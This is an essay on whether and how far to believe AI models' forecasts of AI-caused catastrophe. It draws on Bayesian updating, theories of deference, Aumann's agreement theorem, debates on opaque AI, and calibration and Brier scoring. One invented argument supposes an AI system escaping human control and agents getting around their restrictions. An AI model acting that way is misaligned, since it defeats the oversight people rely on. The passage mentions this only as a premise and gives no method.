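# Accepting an AI's Risk Estimate Without Its Reasoning, and What Makes a Conclusion Checkable

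## What a risk estimate states and what it leaves out

The Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) is a public dashboard on which large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, forecast the probability of catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies how well people and machines predict events, launched it in September 2026. The whole process runs without human forecasters. Like a patient whose surgeon quotes a 6% chance of complications, a reader of the dashboard can see the number but not most of the reasoning behind it. People now have to decide how far to believe or act on an AI's estimate, and what must come with it before someone else can check it, as they have long had to do with estimates from human experts.

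In the Forecasting Research Institute's weekly *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each AI model chooses its own web searches, reads what it finds, and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and the key sources it relied on. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) lists the four models AIRO started with: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. AIRO uses the eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI capability, with one from each model family. The headline figure is the unweighted median of the four forecasts.

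On 10 September 2026 that median was 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by the end of 2050. The forecasts are for a global catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, more than 800 million people, with AI as the "proximate cause". For 2050, the four individual forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so 6% may not be any single model's forecast. Since neither of the middle two can be above 7.5%, neither can be below 4.5%. The three highest forecasts are therefore between 4.5% and 7.5%, while Opus 5's is a quarter of the published median.

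### Conclusion, premises and evidence

AIRO's 6% is a conclusion, meaning a claim that someone argues for. The full conclusion specifies an event, a cause, a deadline and a probability, and changing any of them makes it a different conclusion. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models a question that sounds like AIRO's and got a median of 10%. But Kauk asked about human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity, and set no deadline. That question covers a permanent loss of human control in which nobody dies, which AIRO's headline question leaves out, but not a disaster that kills a billion people and from which the rest recover, which AIRO would count. The gap between 6% and 10% therefore doesn't show that the two groups of models disagree. Anyone who accepts the 6% also needs to know whether "proximate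 cause" in AIRO's wording covers a terrorist who builds a pathogen with a chatbot's help.

A premise is a claim from which someone draws a conclusion, and an inference is the step from premise to conclusion. Evidence consists of observations or data that bear on whether a premise or a conclusion is true. An invented argument for 6% could have three premises: there is a 30% chance that by 2050 somebody builds an AI system able to escape human control; there is a 20% chance that such a system, once built, causes a catastrophe on AIRO's scale before the deadline; and no other route to that catastrophe is likely enough to count. The inference is the multiplication of 30% by 20%, which gives 6%. Measurements of how fast AI capabilities grow would be evidence for the 30%, and records of how AI agents behave when they get around their restrictions would be evidence for the 20%.

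An argument is valid if the conclusion follows from the premises, so that the premises could not all be true and the conclusion false. It is sound if it is valid and the premises are in fact true. The invented argument is valid. Whether it is sound depends on the 30%, the 20% and the dismissal of other routes, and no amount of multiplying settles those. (Much everyday reasoning is looser than this: the premises make the conclusion likely without guaranteeing it. The same two questions still apply, whether the premises are true and how much they support what someone draws from them.)

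A sound argument always has a true conclusion, but a bad argument can have one too. For example, one villager refuses to drink from a well because a comet passed overhead last week and she believes comets poison wells. Her neighbour drinks from it because the water is clear and has no smell, and families have used it for years without anyone falling ill. A laboratory then finds arsenic, which is colourless and does its harm slowly. The first villager was right, but her reason was worthless. Her neighbour's argument was sensible but relied on the false, unstated premise that dangerous water looks or smells bad, or makes people noticeably ill within a few years. Someone who had heard only "unsafe" from one and "safe" from the other could not have told which of them had reasoned better, and would not have known to test for arsenic.

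A bare estimate is a probability given without the premises or evidence behind it. Two forecasters could both publish a 6% risk of catastrophe from different premises. One might put the chance that someone builds the dangerous system at 30% and the chance of catastrophe if they do at 20%, while the other puts them at 60% and 10%. They would want different policies, because the first thinks the system probably won't be built and the second thinks it probably will. If the system then appears in 2035, the first should raise the estimate to 20% and the second to 10%. Someone who had adopted only the 6% figure would know that the risk had risen but not by how much.

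AIRO's estimates for two dates also show that the median rises faster after 2030. It rises by 0.47 percentage points over the first four years and a few months, or roughly 0.11 points a year, and by about 5.5 points over the next twenty years, or roughly 0.28 points a year. Some premise about the 2030s and 2040s has to account for the faster rise. The models may assume more capable systems, more systems in more places, or weaker control over them, and the two percentages are consistent with any of these.

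### A probability for something that happens once

It is not obvious that a premise such as "a 30% chance" can be true or false, because it gives a probability for a single event. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) advises against looking for one meaning of "probability" and lists five: classical, frequency, subjectivist, propensity and logical. The frequency and subjectivist readings matter most for a forecast.

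On the frequency reading, a probability is the share of cases in which something happens. This suits a roulette wheel, which a casino can spin ten thousand times, but the years from 2026 to 2050 will happen only once. A forecaster can still look for a class of similar cases, but there are many candidates, such as past technologies that frightened people, past quarter-centuries, and past encounters between a more capable group and a less capable one. Each gives a different frequency. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2023), in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, discusses it for a person's lifespan, where the right class intuitively depends on all the relevant evidence, but it is unclear which evidence is relevant without already appealing to probabilities. So a forecaster who says "historically, such things happen 2% of the time" has already chosen a reference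 class, and others could dispute that choice.

On the subjectivist interpretation, a probability measures someone's uncertainty. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* gives the example of a coin that has already landed but is hidden under someone's hand. The coin is either heads or tails, and "50%" expresses the speaker's ignorance and willingness to bet at even odds or better. Similarly, a 6% forecast of catastrophe expresses a willingness to bet on it at odds of 6 to 94, or to pay up to six cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it happens. These bets give the number a meaning even if nobody places them.

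The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* notes that philosophers and cognitive scientists use subjective probabilities to model states of opinion, but it is doubtful that a language model's answer reports such a state. Kauk says that model outputs are not beliefs. The same study put its question to every model five times at each setting. Differences between models and settings accounted for only a little over half of the variation among single answers, and the rest came from repeating the question. Averages over five runs were considerably steadier. Still, a person can use a number as a betting price without caring whether the system that produced it believes anything, as people do with the output of a weather simulation. It then matters whether people who bet at such prices would do well over many questions.

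The outcome of a single question may do little to show which of two forecasts was better. GPT-6 Astra put the probability of a catastrophe by the end of 2050 at 7.5%, and Opus 5 put it at 1.5%. If no catastrophe happens, the outcome favours Opus 5 by a ratio of about 1.06 (98.5% to 92.5%). Someone who began undecided between the forecasts, at 50–50, would end near 52–48 after 24 years of waiting. A catastrophe would be more informative, favouring GPT-6 Astra by five to one. Even that would not refute Opus 5's forecast, because a single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%, and events with a probability of 1.5% do sometimes happen.

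Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that top forecasters, human and AI, gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, within the year. It counts this among a run of forecasts that underrated AI progress. Some experts see nothing wrong with these forecasts, because predictions made with 95% confidence should fail one time in twenty, and several misses about AI may amount to one big miss since AI capabilities tend to advance together. Others think the usual forecasting methods work badly for AI. We can't tell who is right from the 5% figure alone. Knowing the forecasters' reasons would help, because a bad premise about the speed of progress would show up there.

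A forecast of human extinction cannot be adequately tested by waiting, because nobody would be left to check it if it came true. In a *Financial Times* column of September 2026, the economist Tim Harford describes the usual remedy for vague prophecy, which is to define the event precisely, set a deadline and wait. He calls waiting "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is the death of all humans. An event at AIRO's threshold of 10% would leave people alive to check the forecast. Harford also sees some value in AIRO's forecasts of much smaller losses, because people can observe those losses and may learn something from them about the large ones.

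### Believing, acting, hearing reasons and checking them

Believing an estimate, acting on it, hearing reasons for it and being able to check those reasons are different things, though discussions of AI risk often conflate them. Believing AIRO's 6% means adopting it as one's own probability. A householder can insure against fire without having a particular probability in mind, and an official could act on AIRO's number while privately thinking it too high, because underestimating the risk could do so much harm. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes making AI-assisted forecasts a trigger for regulation, and such a rule would work the same way whatever the regulator believed. A person can also fully believe the 6% and do nothing because they have found nothing useful to do.

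Hearing the reasons for an estimate doesn't guarantee that people will believe it either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that a "concerned" group of domain experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while a "skeptical" group, mostly people with outstanding forecasting records, put it at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find the questions that divided them, but neither moved much towards the other. A gap of more than a hundredfold remained after a long exchange of reasons between careful people, which is a reason to doubt that AIRO's critics and admirers would agree if the models gave longer explanations.

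A conclusion is checkable when someone other than its author can find out, with reasonable effort, whether the support for it holds. "I have seen the internal test results and they worry me" may be an excellent reason, but an outsider cannot examine it. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* offers a comparison. When Elon Musk says that SpaceX aims to put people on Mars in five to seven years, a listener can ask whether the company has a working vehicle for the trip, or a lander, and get an answer today (no, in both cases). The same article quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who demands that claims about extinction be falsifiable as scientific claims are. That demand is reasonable for the premises behind an estimate, though not for the probability itself, since no single outcome can falsify a figure such as 6%. Meeting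 it would mean stating claims about the present or near future, like those in the Mars example, that would weaken the forecast if they turned out to be false.

### What a short rationale leaves out

Many published probabilities of doom come with little or no reasoning. Insiders call the number p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes the term as shorthand for a best guess and says there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Harford quotes a post in which Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Harford also quotes an interview in which the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton found 10% "not unreasonable" and then said that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

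In AIRO, each model submits a rationale and its key sources with its forecast. A rationale here means the reasons a forecaster states for an estimate, whether or not those reasons produced it. A reader who has both the rationale and the sources can look up a source and see whether it supports what the model took from it. This gives AIRO's forecasts a real but limited advantage over p(doom).

The sources a model relied on do not show a reader what else it found and set aside. A few sentences of explanation can make it plausible that a risk is well above zero and well below one half, but they will seldom explain why the estimate is 6% rather than 3% or 12%. That difference could matter a great deal to a government weighing an expensive precaution. The explanation usually leaves out how much each consideration moved the number and how far the number would fall if one of them turned out to be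 wrong.

Some of the reasons a model gives may also be other people's estimates. Kauk asked models for explanations of at most 150 words and found that 18% of them referred to surveys, polls, experts, researchers or forecasters, even though the models had no web access. More of the answers may have relied on such material in reasoning that the study did not analyse. Kauk concludes that the models' shared answer is unlikely to be an independent judgment. AIRO's models do search the web, where expert polls on AI risk are easy to find. If a rationale rests on such a poll, a reader who looks it up finds another percentage and still has to ask the experts for their premises.

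The published median of 6% raises another difficulty because it is calculated from four forecasts rather than reached through an argument. Any reasons for it are spread across four short rationales, one of which was given for a forecast of 1.5%.

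## How far an unexplained estimate should change a belief

A reader who can't see the reasons behind an estimate can still treat it as evidence, as people do with a smoke alarm. The strength of an alarm as evidence of fire depends on how often it goes off when there is a fire and how often it goes off when someone has only burnt toast.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 2% chance that some hazard is real, and an AI system then raises an alarm about it. The AI raises an alarm with probability 0.6 if the hazard is real and 0.1 if it isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that something is so with the chance that it isn't. A probability of 2% means odds of 2 to 98, or 1:49. The rule is:

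*odds after the report = odds before it × (probability of the report if the hazard is real ÷ probability of the report if it is not)*

The fraction in brackets, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio, is 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6. The odds therefore go from 1:49 to 6:49, which is 6 chances in 55, or 10.9%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 suspected hazards like this one, 20 are real, and the AI raises an alarm about 12 of them. The other 980 aren't real, and it raises false alarms about 98. So 12 of the 110 alarms are genuine. The alarm has multiplied the reader's probability by more than five, and the hazard is still probably not real. (If the AI had stayed silent, the ratio would have been 0.4 ÷ 0.9, and the probability would have fallen to 0.9%.)

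AIRO's models give percentages rather than alarms, but the same rule applies. The likelihood ratio compares how likely a model was to give that percentage if a catastrophe is coming with how likely it was to do so if none is. If a model answers "6%" whatever it has read, the ratio is 1, and its answer shouldn't change anyone's belief. The ratio is close to 1 for a model that repeats a figure from expert surveys. The percentage doesn't include the ratio, so readers have to supply it themselves. For ordinary hazards they could estimate it from past alarms, but they can't do that here because AI has never killed a tenth of humanity.

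### A second alarm

Suppose a second AI, with the same rates of true and false alarms, raises an alarm about the same hazard. If its evidence is independent of the first AI's, the reader multiplies the odds by 6 again, which takes them from 6:49 to 36:49, or a probability of 42%. Independent here means that among real hazards, one alarm makes the other neither more nor less likely, and the same is true among hazards that aren't real. But if the second AI has read the same documents as the first and handles them in the same way, it was bound to raise an alarm once the first one had, whether or not the hazard is real. The ratio for the second alarm is then 1, and the probability stays at 10.9%. Multiplying by 6 again would count the same evidence twice.

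Four independent alarms of this quality would raise the reader's estimate from 2% to 96%, while four based on the same evidence would raise it only to 10.9%. Most real cases fall somewhere in between, and where they fall depends almost entirely on how much the evidence overlaps. AIRO's four models come from two companies, search the same web, and presumably trained on many of the same texts. Their evidence probably overlaps a lot, but an outsider can't say how much.

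A reader can't tell from bare estimates whether they rest on the same evidence. Suppose that two AIs both started from 2% and each now publishes 10.9%. The reader's own estimate should be 10.9% if both AIs relied on the same leaked memo, but 42% if each relied on a different, unrelated laboratory study. A median like AIRO's would be 10.9% in both cases, which is far too low for the two studies. The lists of key sources that AIRO's models submit help somewhat, because a reader can check whether the same report appears in all of them, but they don't show what the models have in common from training.

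### When to adopt the number outright

Deference means adopting a source's estimate as one's own because of who gave it. A reader defers fully to a source about a claim A if, for every number x that the source might give,

*P(A | source says x) = x*

The left-hand side is the reader's probability for A after learning that the source's probability for A is x. If a weather forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain, this reader also believes there is a 60% chance. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) calls a source treated this way an expert, a usage he adapts from Haim Gaifman, whose *A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities* first appeared in the 1980s. Under Bayes' rule, a reader should defer fully if he believes that the source has all of his evidence and more, and draws the right conclusions from it.

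That belief can be wrong in two ways. The forecaster may have plenty of information and be, in Elga's example, dead drunk. Or she may be sober and lack something the listener knows. Elga imagines a listener who has been secretly seeding the clouds. The forecaster, who has no idea of this, puts the chance of rain at 5%. The listener shouldn't adopt her 5%, and he shouldn't ignore her either, because she knows far more than he does about everything except the seeding. He should believe what she would believe if somebody told her about it. Elga calls a source that deserves this treatment a guru and writes the condition as

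*P(H | advisor has P′) = P′(H | X)*

where H is the claim, P′ is the set of probabilities the advisor actually has, and X is the listener's extra information.

A bare estimate gives the reader only P′(H), but the guru condition needs P′(H | X). Suppose an AI puts the risk of a catastrophe at 6%, and an official has read a confidential report of an accident at an AI company. Accidents of this kind are three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming. If the AI had never heard of the accident, and the accident is independent of what the AI did consider, the official should triple the odds from 6:94 to 18:94, which gives 16%. If the AI had already allowed for the accident, perhaps because the story had leaked, the official should stay at 6%. The official can't choose between the two without knowing what went into the estimate. If the estimate came from a chatbot, the official could describe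 the accident and ask again, but may not be free to share the report. If it came from a public dashboard, there is no way to ask.

Even a source with perfect information wouldn't deserve deference whatever it said. If the forecaster announces that it will snow tomorrow, Elga will believe her, but if she announces that it will rain eggplants, he will conclude that she has gone mad. He adds that people should also have some doubt about their own ability to pick good advisors. But Elga also gives a reason not to dismiss a forecast merely because it is surprising. Two friends who are equally good at judging horse races watch the same finish, and each is confident that a different horse won. If one of them could reasonably be 70% sure that he was right, he would have gained evidence that he is the better judge merely by disagreeing with his friend. That is absurd, so he should be only 50% sure.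 A reader who rates an AI's judgment as highly as his own, and then marks it down because its answer differs from his, makes a similar mistake. The eggplant forecast is different because everybody has overwhelming reason to rule it out before hearing it.

Full deference also fails when a source doubts itself. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call an expert modest if she isn't certain that her own opinions are the ones to defer to. In one of their examples, either *a* or *b* is true, and the expert's probability for *a* is 70% if *a* is true and 40% if *b* is true. Anyone who knows this and learns that her probability is 70% can work out that *a* is true, so he should be certain of it rather than match her 70%. An earlier fix, close to Elga's guru condition, was to adopt the opinion she would have if she learned that she was the expert. Dorst and colleagues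 show that this is too weak, because it allows someone to "defer" to an expert who always gives 20% to whichever possibility is true.

"Deference Done Better" proposes that deferring to someone means preferring to have any decision made using her probabilities instead of your own. It proves that this is equivalent to expecting her estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. People usually defer only on particular subjects. They trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain, for example, but not about whether to throw out old food.

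When a reader defers to a source on only one question, it can make sense to let the source decide without adopting its number. Dorst and colleagues give an example with four equally likely cases. In one, the source gives a claim 100%, and the claim is true. In another, it gives 0%, and the claim is false. In the other two, it gives 60%, and the claim is true in one and false in the other. A reader who hears "60%" should therefore be 50% confident in the claim. Suppose a ticket costs 55 cents and pays a dollar if the claim is true. Over the four cases, a reader who always buys loses 20 cents in total, and a reader who never buys breaks even. A reader who lets the source decide buys in three of the cases and makes 35 cents. The post *Local Trust* points out that in such examples the reader chooses to delegate before hearing the source's number. A reader who can wait for the number and correct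 60% to 50% buys only when the source gives 100%, and makes 45 cents.

An agency could sensibly commit in advance to acting on an AI's forecasts while expecting some of the numbers to be off. To correct those numbers, it would need a record of how often events happened when the AI gave them, say, a 60% chance. For a forecast about 2050, the agency would have to rely on the AI's record on easier questions.

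### Agreement through numbers alone

If a reader and an AI are both rational and know each other's estimates, they may seem able to settle their differences without exchanging reasons. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves a theorem to this effect. If two people have the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those current probabilities are equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

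The proof starts by assuming it is common knowledge that Ann's probability for an event is 10% and Bob's is 30%. Ann's private evidence could be any of several things compatible with their common knowledge, and since her 10% is common knowledge, she would arrive at 10% with any of them. The average over these possibilities is also 10%, so the prior must give the event a probability of 10% given their common knowledge. The same reasoning about Bob's private evidence gives 30%. But Ann and Bob share a single prior, which can't give the event two different probabilities given the same common knowledge, so their figures can't differ.

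Aumann's theorem is about people whose probabilities are already common knowledge. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis studied how people might reach that point by telling each other only their probabilities. According to Wikipedia's article on the theorem, they proved that such a dialogue ends in agreement when there are finitely many possibilities. Suppose someone draws a number from 1 to 9 at random, and the question is whether it is 3 or 4. Ann learns only whether the number is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Bob learns only whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8, or is 9. Each knows how the numbers are grouped for the other. The number is 1.

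Ann says one third. Bob says one half, so Ann can tell the number is between 1 and 4. Ann then says one third again. Bob changes his mind even though her estimate hasn't changed, because if the number were 4, she would now be certain of it. Bob can rule out 4, which leaves 1, 2 and 3, so he also says one third. They now agree, though neither has mentioned any evidence.

Agreement of this kind can leave most of the evidence unused. Suppose Ann and Bob each toss a coin, see only their own, and estimate the probability that the two coins match. Both say 50%. They agree, and neither learns anything however often they repeat their estimates, but if Ann said "heads", Bob would know the answer. Two AIs that both publish 6% might be in this position. The estimates exchanged in a dialogue before agreement aren't much of a guide either. According to Wikipedia, Polemarchakis showed that any two finite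 sequences of equal length that end on the same number could be the record of such a dialogue.

The assumptions behind all this are very strong. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) identifies four that Aumann uses in his proof but doesn't state in the theorem. For example, the two people must commonly know which prior they share, that each of them updates it by the standard rule, and that anyone who knows something knows that she knows it. It is hard to see how a person and a language model could satisfy these assumptions. Bob could learn from Ann's unchanged answer because he knew exactly what she might have seen and was sure that she would have reacted to it. Someone who asks a model the same question twice can't reason this way because, as Kauk found, its answer can change with no new evidence.

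Under the theorem, if two parties know each other's estimates and still disagree, at least one of its assumptions has failed. The concerned and sceptical groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study may have started from different priors, or each may have doubted that the other was reasoning well. A reader couldn't tell which from their percentages alone.

### Whether a good argument makes its author irrelevant

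If the AI did show its reasoning, would it still matter that the reasoning came from an AI? Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, gives a well-known answer. A man called Arthur hears a surprising statement about rocks from a famous geologist and judges it 90% probable. He hears an equally surprising one from a fourteen-year-old delinquent and judges it 10% probable. Neither speaker gives a reason, so Arthur has only their standing to go on, and he is right to use it. He then hears two surprising statements about physics. One comes with a detailed explanation and references, the other with an argument that involves several leaps of faith. Here the arguments can do the work. The thesis is that once someone fully knows the argument, the author's authority has nothing to add:

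*P(claim | argument, author) = P(claim | argument)*

A geologist's opinion is evidence about rocks because the rocks affect what she observes, and her observations affect her opinion. Someone who already has her observations and has followed her reasoning would count the same evidence twice if he also gave weight to her opinion. Her opinion doesn't make her observations redundant, though, because someone who knows only that she is a good geologist and what she concluded still has a lot to learn about what she saw.

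This is a strong reason to want arguments from AI systems, but "fully know" is a demanding condition. Most people who read long proofs by a professor and a crank can't find the crank's mistake, and they would be foolish to ignore who wrote each one. An otherwise good argument can also omit a fact that would undermine its conclusion. Readers learn about such omissions mostly from knowing who wrote the argument, how much the writer knows and what the writer wanted. Omissions are an acute problem with language models, which can usually write a fluent case for 1% and a fluent case for 20%, so the quality of the case a reader sees is weak evidence for its conclusion. AIRO's rationales are short, so readers have to depend on the model's reliability for whatever part of the argument is missing.

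### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

John Hardwig started the current philosophical discussion of dependence on others' word in science in 1985. Koskinen (2023) recounts his argument in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*. Large research teams produce results that no single member could justify alone, so either only the team knows the result, or each member knows it even though trust in colleagues replaces much of the justification. Hardwig called the trustworthiness of a community's members "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge". If he is right, having to take someone else's word for AIRO's 6% is not by itself an objection to believing it, since people already take others' word for the age of the universe.

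Alvin Goldman asked in 2001 how a novice can choose between two experts when he can't assess their evidence. He listed five things to look at: the arguments they offer and how well each answers the other, how many other experts agree, what qualified people think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026) draws a parallel with AI, where people have to decide which of many "pseudoexperts" to rely on.

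Goldman's list can be applied to AIRO. Its models don't respond to one another, so a novice can't judge them by a debate. Agreement among them is useful evidence only to the extent that they are independent. Goldman himself stressed this point, since a follower who believes whatever his leader believes adds no further evidence. AIRO chooses models by their score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is a sort of credential, though for general capability and not for judgment about catastrophes. Interests are harder to assess. The companies that train AIRO's models sell AI and might gain from looking safe or from looking powerful, though enthusiasts for AI authorities can claim that a machine itself has no career or salary to protect. The remaining item is the track record, which philosophers have made central to the argument for deferring completely.

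Linda Zagzebski holds that the word of a genuine authority should replace one's own reasons instead of being weighed with them, a view known as preemptionism. Suppose a doctor answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, her patient answers 70% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 34% of questions, and she will be right in about four out of five of those. If the patient always takes her answer, he will be right 90% of the time. If he keeps his own answer in half of the disagreements, picked more or less at random, he will be right 80% of the time. He does best by always deferring to her, which is why preemptionists think any compromise with one's own opinion is irresponsible.

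Opponents of preemptionism, including Jennifer Lackey and Katherine Dormandy, hold the total evidence view, on which an authority's word is a weighty reason to be added to one's other reasons. The example of the doctor and patient also supports this view. When the two agree, their answer is right 95% of the time, and when they disagree, the doctor's answer is right only 79% of the time. A patient who ignores his own opinion will be 90% confident in both cases, which is too low when they agree and too high when they disagree. So a patient who follows preemptionism will choose the answer more likely to be right but misjudge how strongly to believe it. AIRO's output is a probability, so the question here is how strongly to believe, and the total evidence view seems to me the better one for answering it.

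This depends on the patient having reasons that the doctor hasn't already taken into account. If he only repeats what she told him last year, his agreement adds no new evidence. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks people are especially likely to misjudge whether their reasons are new when they deal with AI. A system's impressive record leads users to assume it has already considered whatever they know, and it shows none of the hesitation that reveals a human expert's doubt. Lackey worried that preemption can trap people in a corrupt community whose authorities they have learned not to question, and Lange adds that software that also selects what people read could make the trap harder to notice. Other critics, including Dormandy, object that preemption cuts people off from their own grounds for belief. A human authority can usually offer other grounds instead, but a system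 that returns only an output leaves its user with none.

Lange therefore applies the total evidence view to AI. On this view, users should defer by default to a system that has proved reliable, but withhold or reconsider deference in four circumstances: the question lies outside the area where people have validated the system, the system shows signs of bias or recurring error, a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider. At least two of these apply to AIRO's 6% estimate, because nobody has validated the models on global catastrophes and Opus 5's forecast is a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's. Lange expects few current systems to qualify for deference, and names narrow medical imaging tools with rigorous clinical validation as the ones that come close.

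The rule offers only a choice between deferring and withholding deference, which is odd for a view about weighing evidence. A reader who doesn't defer to AIRO can still assign its forecasts a likelihood ratio nearer to 1 and change his belief a little.

### Systems that nobody can see into

When a patient can't follow a cardiologist's reasoning, another cardiologist can. Possibly nobody can follow the reasoning of the largest AI models, not even the engineers who built them. Koskinen thinks this undermines the usual account of why dependence in science is acceptable. On that account, scientists must trust one another, and trust is more than reliance because, unlike an instrument, a person can betray it. Scientists may rely on an instrument they don't understand as long as somebody trustworthy understands it and answers for it. Koskinen argues that no accountable person understands an opaque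 AI well enough to take full responsibility for it, so scientists who use one are relying on it blindly.

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that responsibility has never required full understanding. Parents answer for the damage a three-year-old does without knowing what went on in the child's brain. Scientists don't fully understand their own thinking either, and the reasons they publish may be rationalisations. Their work is kept reliable by external checks such as peer review, replication and training, and developers and independent auditors can check AI systems externally too. Peters also notes that simple, transparent models often perform as well as opaque ones, so scientists could avoid some of the problem by using them.

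In *Of opaque oracles*, Ortmann offers a counterexample to Koskinen from practice: AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. He argues that scientists can rely on it without trusting it, because trustworthy researchers have tested it and established its reliability for a given purpose. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended a similar position about computer simulations in 2018. They argued that people may believe the results of an opaque process if it mostly gives correct ones. Evidence that it does includes validation against known results, stability when conditions change, a history of successes and failures, and the judgment of experts in the field.

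These replies succeed for AlphaFold2, since a laboratory can determine a protein's shape and compare it with the prediction, but they give much less support to a forecast of catastrophe. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) defends opaque models in science, such as AlphaFold and the weather model GenCast, but only in fields with mature theory, where scientists can build the theory into training and use the model's own confidence to screen out errors. There is no mature theory of how AI might kill 800 million people. Someone who sides entirely with Ortmann and Peters against Koskinen can still say that nobody has shown AIRO's long-range forecasts to be reliable.

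The demand for explanations has met the most resistance in medicine, because a reliable diagnosis can save a life even if it is unexplained. Durán and Karin Jongsma argued in 2021 that trust in medical AI should rest on reliability and doesn't necessarily need transparency. Defenders of explanation can point to a pneumonia project that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. A system that learned readable rules from hospital records correctly found that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia, but this was because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Using the prediction to decide whom to send home would have endangered them. Doctors caught the problem because they could read the rule, and the team decided against using a more accurate neural network that might have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing. A careful trial of the system in use might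 also have exposed the problem, though with some harm to the patients in it. No one can run such a trial on a forecast for 2050, so the case for seeing the reasons is stronger for such forecasts than in medicine.

*AI and the expert* (Ross 2022) describes a dispute over whether people hold AI to a double standard. John Zerilli and colleagues argue that proposed rules would demand more transparency from AI than people demand from each other, and more than is necessary. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh accept that there may be a double standard but think it appropriate. Ross thinks both sides make the wrong comparison. We expect ordinary people to explain important decisions in terms that most people can follow, but we don't expect this of specialists. People who leave their homes when meteorologists warn of a hurricane are acting responsibly even if they don't understand the forecast. Ross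 thinks transparency is mainly a stand-in for trustworthiness, so people may accept opacity if they can establish trustworthiness by other means.

The comparison with specialists only partly holds, for the reason given about cardiologists. Duede argues that the usual grounds for trusting an instrument differ from those for trusting an expert, and that confidence in deep learning, the technique behind these models, reduces to neither. But a reader can doubt AIRO's 6% without holding machines to a higher standard. Geoffrey Hinton's remark that 10% is "not unreasonable" also comes without premises, and he has no record of forecasting human extinction either. Readers who apply the same standard to both will let each figure move their own estimate somewhat.

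## Testing a forecaster whose reasoning is hidden

A racing tipster may refuse to say how he picks his horses, but anyone can write down his tips and compare them with the results. People can test an AI forecaster the same way, provided it answers enough questions whose outcomes become known.

### Scoring forecasts against outcomes

A forecaster is calibrated if the events it gives 10% happen about 10% of the time, the events it gives 50% happen about half the time, and so on. A calibrated forecaster can still be useless. Suppose it rains on 6 of the next 20 days. Nora says "30%" every morning. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone choose a day for a picnic. Omar says "10%" on ten of the days, one of which is wet, and "50%" on the other ten, five of which are wet. He is calibrated too, and his forecasts also discriminate, which means they tend to be higher for the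 days when it rains. Pia divides the days exactly as Omar does but says "0%" and "100%". She discriminates as well as he does but is badly calibrated, because half of the days she gives 100% stay dry.

The Brier score takes account of both qualities. For each forecast, take the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Then square the differences and average them over all N forecasts:

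*Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²*

Lower scores are better, and someone who always says "50%" gets 0.25. Nora scores 0.21, Omar 0.17 and Pia 0.30, so Pia's overconfidence raises her score by more than her discrimination lowers it. Misstating a belief also worsens the expected score. Someone who believes the probability of rain is p and says q expects a score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest when q equals p.

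A Brier score means little by itself, because anyone can score close to 0 when forecasting whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Testers therefore compare forecasters on the same questions, or try to adjust for how hard the questions were.

Researchers have tested a medical model using only its risk scores and patients' diagnoses, without needing to know how it worked. Epic, an American company that sells medical records software, supplied hundreds of hospitals with a proprietary model that scored patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, compared its scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. In random pairs of one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, the model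 gave the patient with sepsis a higher score 63% of the time. Chance would give 50%, and Epic had reported at least 76%. At an alert threshold within the range that Epic recommended, the model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

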